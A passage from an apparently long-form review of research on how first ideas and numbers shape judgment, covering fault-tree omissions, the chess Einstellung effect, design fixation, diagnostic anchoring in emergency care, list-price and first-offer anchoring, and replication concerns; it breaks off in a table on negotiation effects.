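A list of possible causes saves people from thinking of the causes themselves, which helps only if the list is complete. An experiment about cars tested what people do when the list is incomplete.

### The car that won't start

Engineers use fault trees to estimate how likely a complicated system, such as a nuclear power station, is to fail. Somebody has to decide which branches to include. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published a study of whether people notice missing branches. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report the study's main numbers.

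College students saw a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". Two shorter versions each left out three of the named branches. The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and divided them among the branches they could see. The instructions warned them that the named branches probably didn't cover everything.

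Students with the full tree put 7.8 per cent of the failures under "all other problems", and 39 per cent under the starting system, ignition and mischief combined. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put 46.8 per cent under "all other problems", but they put 14 per cent there. Students whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches should have put 61.1 per cent there, but they put 22.7 per cent.

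We can also work out what the students would have answered if they had forgotten the missing causes completely. Their estimates for the remaining branches would have risen in proportion to total 100 per cent. The table compares these estimates with their actual answers.

| Who, and which branches were missing | "All other" if people forget the missing causes | Actual "all other" | "All other" if people remember them all |
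|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 12.8 | 14.0 | 46.8 |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 16.7 | 22.7 | 61.1 |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 9.7 | 21.5 | 44.1 |

The top row is almost exactly what we would expect if the students had completely forgotten causes such as ignition faults. That would give 43.2 per cent for the battery, 31.6 for fuel and 12.4 for the engine, and the students' averages were 43.2, 30.9 and 11.6.

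The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics got about a third of the way from ignoring the omissions completely to the right answer, whereas the students got 4 per cent of the way with the same tree and 14 per cent with the other. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shorter one, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. They still left out half of what they should have included, in a subject they worked on every day.

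"The right answer" here means the answer that agrees with the group who saw the full tree. Nobody counted real breakdowns, and the full tree may itself have distorted people's estimates. The original paper, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (reprinted in 2012), also found that people thought a branch more important when they saw it split in two. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) later built a general theory on effects like this one, proposing that people judge a hypothesis more probable when somebody spells out its parts. If so, the students with the full tree probably gave the named branches too much weight, and the truth lies between the two groups' estimates. At least one group was badly wrong, but the experiment can't show how much of the error came from each.

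Psychologists also disagreed about why so little probability moved to "all other problems". People may not think of the missing causes. They may think of them but assign them to a remaining branch, for example by counting a corroded cable as a battery problem. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, much as people assume that a number in a question is there for a reason. Only the first explanation is a failure to generate hypotheses, since someone who counts the cable as a battery problem has thought of it.

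Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested these explanations separately. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, asked people to list causes to see which ones they forgot, and asked people to sort causes into branches to see which were ambiguous. Credibility explained none of the shortfall. Forgotten causes were a problem throughout, and ambiguity added to it where a tree's designers couldn't remove it. These results support the original interpretation, although some of the 1978 effect probably came from uncertainty about which branch a cause belonged in.

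### The chess players who stopped too soon

People can miss a cause because a fault tree leaves it out. Chess players can see every piece on the board, so missing information can't explain why they overlook a move.

The chess experiments build on a puzzle that Abraham Luchins used in 1942, in which people measure out water with jugs of different sizes. He gave them five problems that all needed the same long method, then two that they could solve either that way or by a much shorter one. More than 80 per cent kept using the long method. He then gave them a problem that only the short method could solve, and 64 per cent failed it, compared with 5 per cent of a control group that hadn't practised the long method. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

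Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?*, tested whether a first idea also hides better ones from experts in their own field. They showed 34 strong chess players a position in which White could force checkmate in two ways. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that every serious player learns early. The other took three moves but was less familiar. The researchers told the players to find the shortest win and to think aloud, with no time limit.

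Players who missed the three-move win then saw the same position with one black bishop moved to a square that prevented the smothered mate but still allowed the three-move win. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only this second position, to establish how hard the three-move win is to find. Chess ratings have a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200, so each group's ratings show how far it stood above the average rated player.

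| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the short win, smothered mate possible (%) | Found it, smothered mate impossible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 5.5 | 100 | not tested |
| International Masters | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| Masters | 4 | 18 | 100 |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0 | 100 |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63 |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13 |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0 |

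Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the familiar solution reduced experts to the level of players three standard deviations weaker. International Masters who could see the smothered mate did about as well as Class A players who couldn't, and Masters about as well as Class B players. The estimate is imprecise because the groups had only 6 to 11 players, and because Candidate Masters and Class C players both scored zero, so they would have matched however large the real difference between them was.

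Other experts overestimated how many players would find the shorter win, which looks obvious to anybody who already knows it's there. Twelve players who had been shown both wins guessed that 59 per cent of Candidate Masters and 74 per cent of Masters would find it.

Every player, including the Grand Masters, noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Skill didn't prevent this, but the Grand Masters found the shorter win in a median of 7 seconds. Players who failed searched for 8 or 9 seconds before declaring the smothered mate the shortest win. Bilalić and colleagues conclude from these times that the successful players weren't merely more persistent, and they are right that those players didn't search for longer.

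The times also suggest a less dramatic explanation for the failures. Candidate Masters took two minutes on average to find the short win when the smothered mate was disabled, but they gave up after 8 seconds when the smothered mate was available. Eight seconds is too little time to find such a win even without another idea in the way, so part of the effect must be that people stop looking once they have a good answer. Lieder's model treats similar early stopping as a sensible use of time, but it wasn't sensible here, because the players had all the time they wanted and instructions to find the shortest win.

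### Where the players were looking

Eye-tracking suggests that the players' search was biased even before they stopped early. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) summarise an experiment with two new groups of Candidate Masters, in which each group saw only one of the positions. They measured how long the players looked at the squares that matter only for the smothered mate and at those that matter only for the short win.

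None of the players who could use the smothered mate found the short win. They said they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the smothered-mate squares until they announced their answer, and they spent little time on the squares that mattered for the short win. Players who could not use the smothered mate first looked equally at both sets of squares, then settled on the ones that mattered shortly before they found the win. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, the original report of the eye-tracking, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) argue that the first idea controls what people attend to afterwards, without their knowing it.

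The chess players' eyes went to the evidence for their first idea, as selective accessibility would predict. The eye-tracking study by Yu and colleagues left open whether the same happens with numerical anchors. The players may have been double-checking the smothered mate, which requires looking at those squares, but they were supposed to be looking for a better solution and thought they were.

The familiar idea also slowed experts after it had stopped working. Experts who started with the position without the smothered mate found the short win in 37 seconds on average. Experts of similar strength who had first seen the position with the smothered mate took 78 seconds, despite their extra experience with a nearly identical board.

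Whether a first idea keeps people's attention depends on how good it is. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, recorded the eye movements of experts and novices on positions where the familiar move was either good but not the best, or a blunder. When it was good, the players who chose it kept looking at it throughout. When it was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it and gradually looked elsewhere. Chess is therefore a better guide to ideas that are adequate but not quite right, which give no sign that anything is wrong, than to false ideas that people can check. A doctor who finds a diagnosis that explains most of the symptoms is in a similar position to the players who chose the good move.

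The result on skill goes against an older belief that experts are the most rigid people in their field. Jennifer Wiley found in 1998 that people who knew a lot about baseball did worse on word puzzles that misleadingly suggested baseball. But Bilalić and colleagues point out that these people were experts in baseball, not in word puzzles. In chess, more knowledge meant less fixation, at least at the very top. Similarly, people who think they know more about a subject are less anchored by numbers. Few chess players reach the level where skill reduced fixation, since even the Candidate Masters, who fell short of it, were three standard deviations better than the average rated player.

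Memory research offers a simpler case of ideas blocking other ideas. People recall fewer names of American states if an experimenter starts them off with some examples, an effect psychologists call part-set cuing. The examples get in the way of the other names, even though they give people no reason to stop searching. Bilalić and colleagues think a similar mechanism may lie behind the chess result, but this remains a proposal.

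### Copying the example

David Jansson and Steven Smith coined the term "design fixation" in 1991. *Where next for fixation*, a 2017 review, quotes their definition of it as "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits what designers produce. In Jansson and Smith's experiments, the problem statement included a picture of an example design, and participants' designs shared features of the example.

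A designer can copy a feature of an example and still have many ideas, such as ten bicycle racks that all use the same kind of clamp. Copying can also be reasonable, because designers can usually learn something about what a client wants from an example in the brief. Experiments are therefore more useful when they test whether people copy the parts of an example that are bad for the purpose.

*Fixation Effects: Do They Exist in Design Problem Solving?* (1993) reports that attempts to replicate the effect were largely unsuccessful. In some conditions, apparent fixation was closely related to how familiar people already were with existing designs of that kind. If a designer has already seen a hundred bicycle racks of one type, a picture of that type adds little, and any similarity between the picture and the designer's sketch may come from the racks seen earlier.

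Design fixation nonetheless became a productive area of research over the following decades. Crilly (2019), in *Methodological diversity and theoretical integration*, even asks whether the researchers have become fixated on their own research designs. But the field's growth doesn't resolve the doubts raised in 1993, and design fixation is weaker evidence that a first idea hides others than the fault-tree or chess experiments.

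### Few ideas and a lot of confidence

People who jump to conclusions need very little evidence before they feel sure. Psychologists had studied this habit in patients with schizophrenia before Sanchez and Dunning (2021) studied it in people without the diagnosis. They found it was associated with reasoning errors, odd beliefs such as conspiracy theories, and overconfidence. They attributed these problems to a lack of deliberate thinking, not to unusually strong first impressions.

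*Jumping to fixations* (2024) adds a measure of hypothesis generation. It tries to explain why people who jump to conclusions often feel that they have done plenty of research. In one study, participants came up with explanations for uncertain events before they looked for any evidence. Those who tended to jump to conclusions produced fewer explanations and were more confident that one of them was right. In another, participants could either think of alternatives or look for support for their initial explanation. Those who tended to jump to conclusions chose support more often, so they may well have spent many hours researching a single idea.

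The fault trees also produced fewer ideas and more confidence. A student who forgets the ignition has to assign its share of the failures to something else, so the battery gets a larger share. The same would happen to anyone who divides their confidence among the explanations they have thought of, as people do in Dasgupta's sampling model. But the 2024 studies compare different kinds of people and didn't give participants a first idea, so the results can't show that having one early kept the others away. A dislike of thinking hard would lead people both to produce short lists and to stop checking.

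### Which of these are anchoring

Chapman and Johnson prefer to limit anchoring to uninformative numbers, and by that definition none of the findings in this section count as anchoring. If the definition also includes ideas, design fixation fits best, because people are given an example and their designs move towards it. But design fixation also has the worst replication record of these findings.

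The fault-tree experiment resembles anchoring in that the experimenters chose what people saw, and the visible branches gained at the expense of the missing ones. But no branch came first, and the effect came from what was absent, so it is better called an effect of omission, or of availability, the tendency to judge causes by how easily they come to mind. The chess players did have a first idea, but it came from their own training, much as the 32°F in Epley and Gilovich's work came from participants' own knowledge. The experimenters measured whether the players thought of a better solution at all, not how far an estimate moved. The Einstellung effect is therefore the strongest evidence here about hypothesis generation, but it differs from anchoring on a number from a wheel of fortune. Jumping to conclusions is a trait, and belongs with anchoring only as a possible explanation of who is prone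 to it.

To settle the matter, researchers could give people the same unexplained event, suggest a different cause to each group at random, and count the other causes each group lists. This would be easy to do with the car that won't start.

### A suspect out of a million

In his LessWrong essay *Privileging the hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks whether a first idea deserved people's attention to begin with. He imagines a murder with no fingerprints or witnesses in Largeville, a town of a million people. A detective suggests, for no particular reason, that a resident named Mortimer Q. Snodgrass might have committed it. Yudkowsky thinks this suggestion alone wrongs Snodgrass.

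The argument depends on how much evidence it takes to single somebody out. One bit of evidence is an observation twice as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false, so each bit doubles the odds. If everybody in Largeville is equally suspect, the odds against Snodgrass start at 999,999 to 1. Twenty bits multiply his odds by 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, which makes his guilt about as likely as not. Another seven bits raise the probability past 99 per cent. About three quarters of the evidence needed to convict him therefore goes into getting from a million people to one serious suspect, and the detective has skipped that step. Yudkowsky gives the example of a billion boxes, one of which holds a diamond. It takes 27 bits to narrow the boxes down to ten, and only 4 more to have a better than even chance of picking the right one.

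Considering too few hypotheses can make people misjudge real evidence when it arrives. In the essay, three detectives each name a personal enemy as a suspect. The suspects are the brown-haired Snodgrass, a black-haired man and a blonde woman. A witness then reports that the murderer had brown hair, and the police conclude that it was Snodgrass. If half of Largeville has brown hair, the report is one bit of evidence, which raises the probability that Snodgrass is guilty from one in a million to one in 500,000. The police think the probability has risen from one in three to certainty because they divided all their suspicion among three people, just as the students divided all the breakdowns among the branches on the page.

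Tversky and Koehler have some evidence that people overrate whatever they are asked about. They asked each person what percentage of couples have a certain number of children, taking that number from the last digit of the person's phone number. The estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100 per cent. Because the number came from their own phone number, people couldn't have taken it as a hint from the experimenter about family size. Random error might explain some of the excess, since it tends to push estimates of small percentages upwards, and few couples have, for example, eight children.

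Several readers of the essay objected that the fact that someone has suggested an idea is often evidence for it. One said that if a tradition thousands of years old held that a certain spot was the site of Troy, it would be strange to give that spot no more attention than any other hill. Another pointed out that a person who hears "don't touch the stove when it's red" should favour the hypothesis that red stoves burn people over the hypothesis that they win lotteries, because somebody presumably got burned and passed on the warning.

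A little arithmetic shows how strong this objection is. Suppose that a detective's hunches are right one time in a hundred, and that the wrong ones fall on other residents at random. Then the person he names has a 1 per cent chance of being guilty, up from one in a million, so the hunch alone provides about 13 of the 20 bits. When someone who knows even a little about a subject mentions one possibility among a million, that is a great deal of evidence for it.

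Yudkowsky's rule is compatible with this, because he allows that the detective may have hearsay or some other reason that no court would accept. He objects to naming a suspect for no reason. The disagreement is then about how often people make suggestions for no reason, and in ordinary life it can't be very often. Customers who blame the battery have usually heard the car. The rule matters most when the person making the suggestion has a motive unconnected with the truth, like the detectives who name their enemies or the deceivers who plant false leads.

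The figure of 20 bits also assumes that everybody is equally likely to be the murderer at the start. If the victim's husband has a one in ten chance before any investigation, just over three bits would bring him to even odds, and the police already have reason to talk to him. People can also disagree about how many alternatives there are. Yudkowsky's real target in the essay is quantum mechanics, where he thinks single-world theories get attention by historical accident, ahead of a trillion better ideas. One reader replied that there are only two hypotheses, one world or many. Another compared this with a man who puts his chance of winning the lottery at fifty-fifty because either he wins or he doesn't.

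Finally, an unlikely idea can still be worth considering. It can be sensible to check a cause with a one in a thousand chance if the check takes a minute and the cause is dangerous. Another reader added that privileging a hypothesis isn't a logical error, and is only a bad idea because of human biases. Somebody who could think about Snodgrass for an afternoon and still put his guilt at one in a million would do him no harm. The chess players suggest that this is hard, since they couldn't look away from their first idea even when they tried.

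## What a first value does to later decisions

In an emergency department, a triage nurse asks each new patient what is wrong and writes down a reason for the visit, which the doctor often reads before meeting the patient. This note may affect which tests the doctor orders, even though the nurse has nothing to gain, unlike a prosecutor who asks a judge for a particular sentence.

### Heart failure or a blood clot

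Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, examined 108,019 emergency visits to 104 US Veterans Affairs facilities between 2011 and 2018. Every patient had already been diagnosed with congestive heart failure and arrived short of breath. Heart failure causes breathlessness, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can be fatal. In 4.1 per cent of visits the nurse's note mentioned heart failure, for example as "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath/congestive heart failure) instead of just "SOB".

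The results in the table are adjusted for age, other illnesses, several risk factors for clots and the severity of the heart failure. They compare visits to the same doctor, so they don't reflect differences between cautious and relaxed doctors.

| Outcome | Note mentioned heart failure | Note didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tested for a clot (%) | 8.8 | 13.4 |
| Average wait for that test (minutes) | 90.4 | 74.9 |
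| Doctor ordered the usual blood test for heart failure (%) | 78.0 | 71.1 |
| Doctor found a clot during the visit (%) | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Doctors found a clot within 30 days, visit included (%) | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Doctors tested for clots about a third less often when the note mentioned heart failure, but these patients turned out to have clots about as often as the others, as the last row shows. Testing them less could have been sensible, because nurses didn't write these notes at random, and the patients in question had more severe heart failure and fewer risk factors for clots. But if the note were a good sign that a patient had no clot, fewer of these patients should have turned out to have one.

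The check is a good idea but not very precise. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.23 percentage points fewer clots to 0.36 more, so the true risk might have been about a fifth lower when the note mentioned heart failure. In that case, a doctor who tested in proportion to risk would have been right to cut testing by a fifth, which is still less than the actual cut. Ly and colleagues also assume that a clot found within 30 days was there during the visit. Some patients may have developed one later, perhaps while in hospital with heart failure, which would make the note look less informative than it was.

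The claim about delayed diagnosis has weaker support than the claim about testing. The notes mentioned heart failure for only about 4,400 visits. Before adjustment, doctors found a clot during 0.05 per cent of these visits (about two patients). At the rate for the other visits, they would have found about eleven. Even when the notes didn't mention heart failure, doctors found only about one in five of the clots during the visit itself, so most delays must have other causes, as Ly and colleagues accept.

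Hospital records also don't show what influenced the doctor. A patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart again" probably tells the doctor the same thing, so the patient's own theory may have been the anchor. A nurse may also know that a patient comes in with heart failure every few months. The records list tests but not the diagnoses a doctor considered. Missing a clot is a failure of hypothesis generation only if the doctor never thought of it, and some doctors may have considered a clot and judged it unlikely.

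Researchers also disagree about whether to call this effect anchoring. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, a reply to two critics, Ly and Song (2023) agree that earlier research on anchoring used numbers and that controlled experiments would help. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* treats a triage label as a possible anchor, but holds that anchoring sets a reference point and doesn't fundamentally change how people search for evidence. By that definition, a doctor who orders fewer scans shows something closer to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. The two are hard to separate under the selective accessibility account, in which an anchor works by causing a one-sided search.

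### The price on the listing

Researchers can't easily give doctors false triage notes, but they can assign a house's list price at random. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale did this in a 1987 study that Scott Plous describes in his textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*. Dozens of estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, spent twenty minutes looking round one of two houses for sale and received a ten-page packet with the details an agent would normally use, including recent sale prices nearby. The packets for each house differed only in the list price, which was about 12 per cent below the official appraisal, 4 per cent below, 4 per cent above or about 12 per cent above.

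These are the agents' average answers for the more expensive house, which had an official appraisal of $135,000.

| List price | Appraised value | Reasonable price to pay | Lowest offer to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $111,454 | $111,136 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $123,209 | $122,254 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | $124,653 | $121,884 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | $127,318 | $123,818 |

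The agents' appraisals rose by $14,550 between the lowest and highest list prices, which were $30,000 apart, for an anchoring index of 0.49. Nearly all of the rise came in the first step, from $119,900 to $129,900, when appraisals went up by more than $10,000. They rose by less than $2,000 over the next $20,000. Some of this unevenness is probably chance, because the agents were split among eight combinations of house and price, and each average comes from only a handful of them. Agents may also be used to optimistic sellers and discount a high price, while a surprisingly low one makes them wonder what is wrong with the house.

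The random assignment in this study proves that the list price moved the valuations. It doesn't prove that the agents were wrong to let it, because they didn't know the price was random, and a real list price usually reflects something the seller knows. The agents given the highest list price also came closest to the official appraisal. The best evidence of a mistake is that the agents took pride in ignoring the asking price, according to the Keller Center's *Thinking, Fast and Slow in Real Estate Sales*, an article on Kahneman's account of the study.

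Only about one agent in ten named the list price among the top three considerations behind their figures. Plous suggests that some were reluctant to admit relying on it and that many did not realize they had. Others may have considered it but ranked it lower. Business students with no experience of selling houses did the same exercise. Kahneman puts the anchoring effect at 41 per cent for the agents and 48 per cent for the students, and says the main difference was that the students conceded that the price had influenced them. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports a later experiment in which the effect was 67 per cent for agents and 86 per cent for undergraduates. Experience seems to help a little, but the list price still had a considerable influence on the professionals in both studies.

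### One price after another

If an agent values a house too low and then uses that figure as the standard for the next valuation, the mistake carries over. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argued in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) that this routinely happens to consumers.

In one experiment, 55 business students looked at six products, including a cordless keyboard, two wines and some Belgian chocolates. For each product, they wrote whether they would buy it for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then gave the most they would pay. Some of these answers could lead to a real purchase. The fifth of students with the highest digits would pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest digits. For the chocolates, the averages were $21 and $10. The digits in the top fifth were probably about 80 higher on average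 than those in the bottom fifth. Dividing the price differences by 80 gives an anchoring index of roughly 0.14 for the chocolates and 0.49 for the keyboard.

The students were much more consistent about which product was better. More than 95 per cent put a higher price on the keyboard than on the cordless trackball, and most valued the wine with the higher rating above the other. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, and they attribute it to people having only a rough range of acceptable prices. Suppose someone would accept anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If her digits are 25 and she happens to accept the ordinary wine at $25, she has to price the rare one above $25 to be consistent. If her digits were 08, she might settle on $12 and $20, which are lower prices but still rank the rare wine above the ordinary one.

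Economists infer what people value from how their purchases respond to prices. But if shoppers are only staying consistent with an arbitrary first decision, they will still buy less when prices rise, so the demand curve will look normal without revealing what the goods are worth to them.

Social security digits can't be a clue to the price of a keyboard, so the first experiment is nearly a pure test of an arbitrary number. It is a weaker test of whether a first price affects later ones, because the students encountered their digits again before every product. The second experiment, which avoided this problem, had 132 participants, mostly MIT students, who listened to an unpleasant 30-second tone. One group then said whether they would hypothetically hear it again for 10 cents, a second group answered the same question for 50 cents, and a third group got no such question. Everyone then named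 the payment they would need to hear tones of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, giving nine answers in all.

For each tone, a computer drew a random price. If it was higher than the participant's price, the participant heard the tone and received the computer's price; otherwise, nothing happened. The participant's price affected only whether they heard the tone, not how much they received, so their best strategy was to state the lowest price they would accept. The average over the nine prices was 59.6 cents in the group that started with 50 cents, 39.8 in the group that started with 10, and 43.9 in the group with no starting price. The anchoring index is again about 0.49. Compared with the group with no starting price, the high anchor raised the average by about 16 cents and the low one lowered it by about 4.

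A single hypothetical question affected even people who had heard the tone themselves and had money at stake. The weakness is that the experimenters chose the 10 or 50 cents, so participants could have taken it as a hint about the going rate for listening to unpleasant noises. They had little left to infer, though, because they had all heard a sample and all saw the same range of prices that the computer might draw.

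### Smaller effects in later studies

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated parts of this work in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*. *Maniadis, Tufano, and List (2014) on Anchoring Effects* (2015), a summary on an economics blog, reports that they found some anchoring, at about half the original size or less. Uri and colleagues disputed this replication's conclusion. Both sides can be partly right, since a small replication may be too imprecise to distinguish a full-sized effect from one half as large.

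Maniadis and colleagues also argued for distrusting first findings in general. The chance that a significant result is false depends on the significance level, the study's power (its chance of detecting a real effect), how plausible the idea was beforehand and how many teams are working on the question. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 ideas that researchers test are true, studies have a power of 80 per cent and the significance level is 5 per cent. If one team tests each idea, 80 true ideas and 45 false ones produce a significant result, so 64 per cent of the significant results are right. If ten teams test each idea and any one success gets published, nearly all the 100 true ideas succeed, but so do about 360 of the 900 false ones, so only 22 per cent of the ideas that succeed are true.

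Anchoring on prices is more plausible to begin with than that, because anchoring on factual questions is so well established. If the odds beforehand were even, the same calculation for a single team gives a 94 per cent chance that a positive finding is true. The argument is therefore a weak reason to doubt that the effect on prices exists. It is more useful as a reminder that a first estimate of the effect's size may be too high.

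The meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, *Anchoring in Economics*, bears this out. Its measure is the correlation between the anchor and the price that a person would pay or accept, and the average is 0.27 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.34). If half the people in a study get a high anchor and half a low one, that corresponds to a d of about 0.55, compared with 0.825 in the general literature. Effects have tended to shrink since the early studies. The kind of anchor made a large difference:

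| Anchor | Studies | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Openly random, such as social security digits | 23 | 0.21 |
| Fixed number with no explanation | 20 | 0.28 |
| Number related to the product, such as a price someone else paid | 10 | 0.42 |

We would expect this order if people give more weight to numbers that might mean something, as they should. The top row is therefore the best guide to how far people's prices move for no good reason, and its effect is about half as large as the one in the bottom row. In Ariely and colleagues' first experiment, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. With 55 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be statistically significant, so a study of that size that found only the average effect for a random number would have missed that threshold.

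Studies that paid every participant according to their answers had a lower average correlation (0.16) than studies that paid nobody (0.31), but the difference disappeared after Li and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) contrast the robust effects in classic tasks with inconsistent results for prices.

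Anchors may also affect some people's earnings more than others'. Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2017), in *It's education, not gender*, asked participants from outside the usual student pool what wage they wanted for a task. An anchor had a larger effect on people with less education and less experience of paid work. Women and men differed in susceptibility only because their education and work histories differed. This is one experiment, and research on who is easily anchored has replicated poorly. But an arbitrary figure in a wage discussion may do the most harm to people who have few past wages to compare it with.

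### How long the effect lasts

Nine prices in a 25-minute session is a short series, but a first value may still have an effect after the session ends. Mussweiler found that a comparison still affected estimates a week later, and Yoon and Fong found that anchors affected valuations after eight weeks. A price heard in one shop could influence what a person will pay in another a month later. Shoppers normally see more relevant prices in the meantime, though, and neither finding shows that they would still rely on the old one.

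People may keep using a first value after they learn that it is wrong. In a 1975 experiment that *What have I just done?* describes, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Stuart Hubbard had people sort real suicide notes from fake ones and then told them how well they had done. Even after the experimenter explained that this feedback was completely false, people who had received better feedback gave higher estimates of how many notes they had sorted correctly. This isn't the standard anchoring procedure, and something other than anchoring may explain the result. For example, someone who hears that she is good at the task may think of reasons why she would be, and still believe them after the feedback is retracted.

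In the same article, Nathan Cheek, Sarah Coe-Odess and Barry Schwartz tested whether standard anchors affect what people remember of their own behaviour. In one study, 109 people each answered 22 easy arithmetic problems correctly and then estimated how many they had solved. Those first asked whether the number was more or less than 33 estimated 29 on average, those asked about 11 estimated 16.5, and those given no anchor estimated 15.9. Other participants climbed 23 stairs and then estimated how many there had been. They guessed 28 on average after an anchor of 35 and about 20 after an anchor of 11. People judged their own behaviour no better than they judged other people's.

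Participants might have taken these numbers as hints, so Cheek and colleagues repeated both studies with anchors that couldn't possibly be right. The effects were smaller but still there.

A wrong estimate of how well you will do can also change what you do next. Plous describes a 1986 experiment by Daniel Cervone and Philip Peake in which arbitrary anchors changed people's estimates of how well they would do at a set of problems, and those estimates affected how long they kept working. Someone who expects to solve few problems and gives up early may well solve few, and so have no reason to question the original number. This is much less likely when the estimate is of something the person can't affect, such as the length of the Mississippi.

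### Last month's figure

Forecasters of inflation or company profits start from the latest published figure, which nobody planted and which it is sensible to use. A forecast close to last month's inflation rate is not evidence of anchoring, because next month's rate is usually close to last month's. Auction prices raise the same problem, as with the classic cars whose prices followed the price of the car sold just before.

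Economists can still look for mistakes by checking whether forecast errors are predictable. Suppose inflation was 2 per cent last month and the best possible forecast for this month is 3.2. Forecasters who lean too heavily on last month's figure might say 2.8. On average the actual rate will then come out 0.4 points above their forecast. If the best forecast had been 0.8, they would have said 1.2, and the rate would have come out 0.4 points below. So the test is:

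average error = b × (forecast − last value)

Here the error is the actual value minus the forecast, and b is 0.5. Forecasters who use the last value well have a b of zero, and those who stray too far from it have a negative b. Like the 30-day diagnoses in the emergency study, this check uses the outcome to measure how useful the first value was. It would also work for a doctor or forecaster who starts from a software suggestion.

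A positive b is not enough to show that forecasters are anchored, especially if the forecast is an average over many of them. If each forecaster has private information about the coming figure that is half noise, each should move only halfway from last month's figure towards what that information suggests. Averaging a hundred such forecasts cancels most of the noise, but the average has still moved only halfway, so its errors are predictable even though every forecaster acted sensibly. Researchers testing for anchoring therefore need each forecaster's own record.

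Forecasters may stay close to the last figure to protect their reputation, since a bold forecast that turns out wrong is more embarrassing than a cautious one. Researchers looking back may also know how quickly the economy was changing, which the forecasters couldn't yet have known. Laboratory experiments rule out these explanations by using random numbers as anchors, but professional forecasters don't start from random numbers.

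## Anchors set by an opponent in bargaining, pricing and court

A planted anchor is one that someone chooses in order to move another person's judgment. Sellers, plaintiffs' lawyers and prosecutors pick the first number that a buyer, jury or judge hears, and they gain if it moves the final number in their favor. Last month's inflation rate can also anchor a forecaster, but nobody picks it to mislead.

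A planted anchor can still carry information. Suppose every seller in a town asks 10 per cent more than she expects to get. A buyer who knows this can work out from an asking price of $110,000 that the seller expects $100,000. If sellers add anything from nothing to 50 per cent, he learns only that she expects between about $73,000 and $110,000. If a seller risks nothing by asking for more, she has no reason to stop at any particular figure, and he learns nothing from her price. The weight a target should give a planted anchor therefore depends on how predictably people exaggerate and what they risk by doing it. That weight is usually above zero, so part of the anchor's effect is justified.

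### First offers

*First offers as anchors* (2001), by Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler, reports three experiments in which people bargained as buyers and sellers. Whichever side made the first offer got the better deal on average, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price. The advantage disappeared when the other side used a version of consider-the-opposite, focusing on facts that didn't fit the offer, such as the opponent's alternatives.

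Orr and Guthrie, in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* (2006), pooled 19 results from simulated negotiations and found a correlation of 0.497 between the opening figure and the outcome. They wrongly take this to mean that each extra dollar in the opening offer adds about fifty cents to the final price. A correlation measures how closely two numbers move together, not how far one moves when the other changes. In one of their own studies, buyers of a used truck received a tip that the seller could get $15,000, $17,500 or $20,000 elsewhere, and paid an average of $18,110, $18,742 or $19,733 respectively. The price rose by about 32 cents for each extra dollar in the tip, although the correlation was 0.78.

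The correlation was weaker when negotiators knew something about their opponent's position (0.38) than when the opening figure was the only price they had (0.54). Sensible bargainers would show the same pattern, since they should rely less on an opponent's number when they have other evidence. Orr and Guthrie also report a weaker correlation for experienced negotiators, at 0.37. But their table lists only two studies of such people, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.78. No average of those two can be 0.37, so their result on experience is best ignored.

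*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025), a much larger meta-analysis, pooled 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. It separates the advantage of going first from the advantage of asking for a lot. The table gives effect sizes as Hedges' g, and a minus sign means a worse result for the person making the offer.

| Comparison | Average effect | After correction for publication bias |
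|---|---|---|
| Price: going first or second | 0.42 | −0.13 to 0.32 |
| Price: ambitious or moderate first offer | 1.14 | 0.32 to 0.56 |
| Reaching a deal: ambitious or moderate first offer | −0.42 | No bias found |
| Other side's satisfaction: ambitious or moderate first offer | −0.40 | −0.34 |

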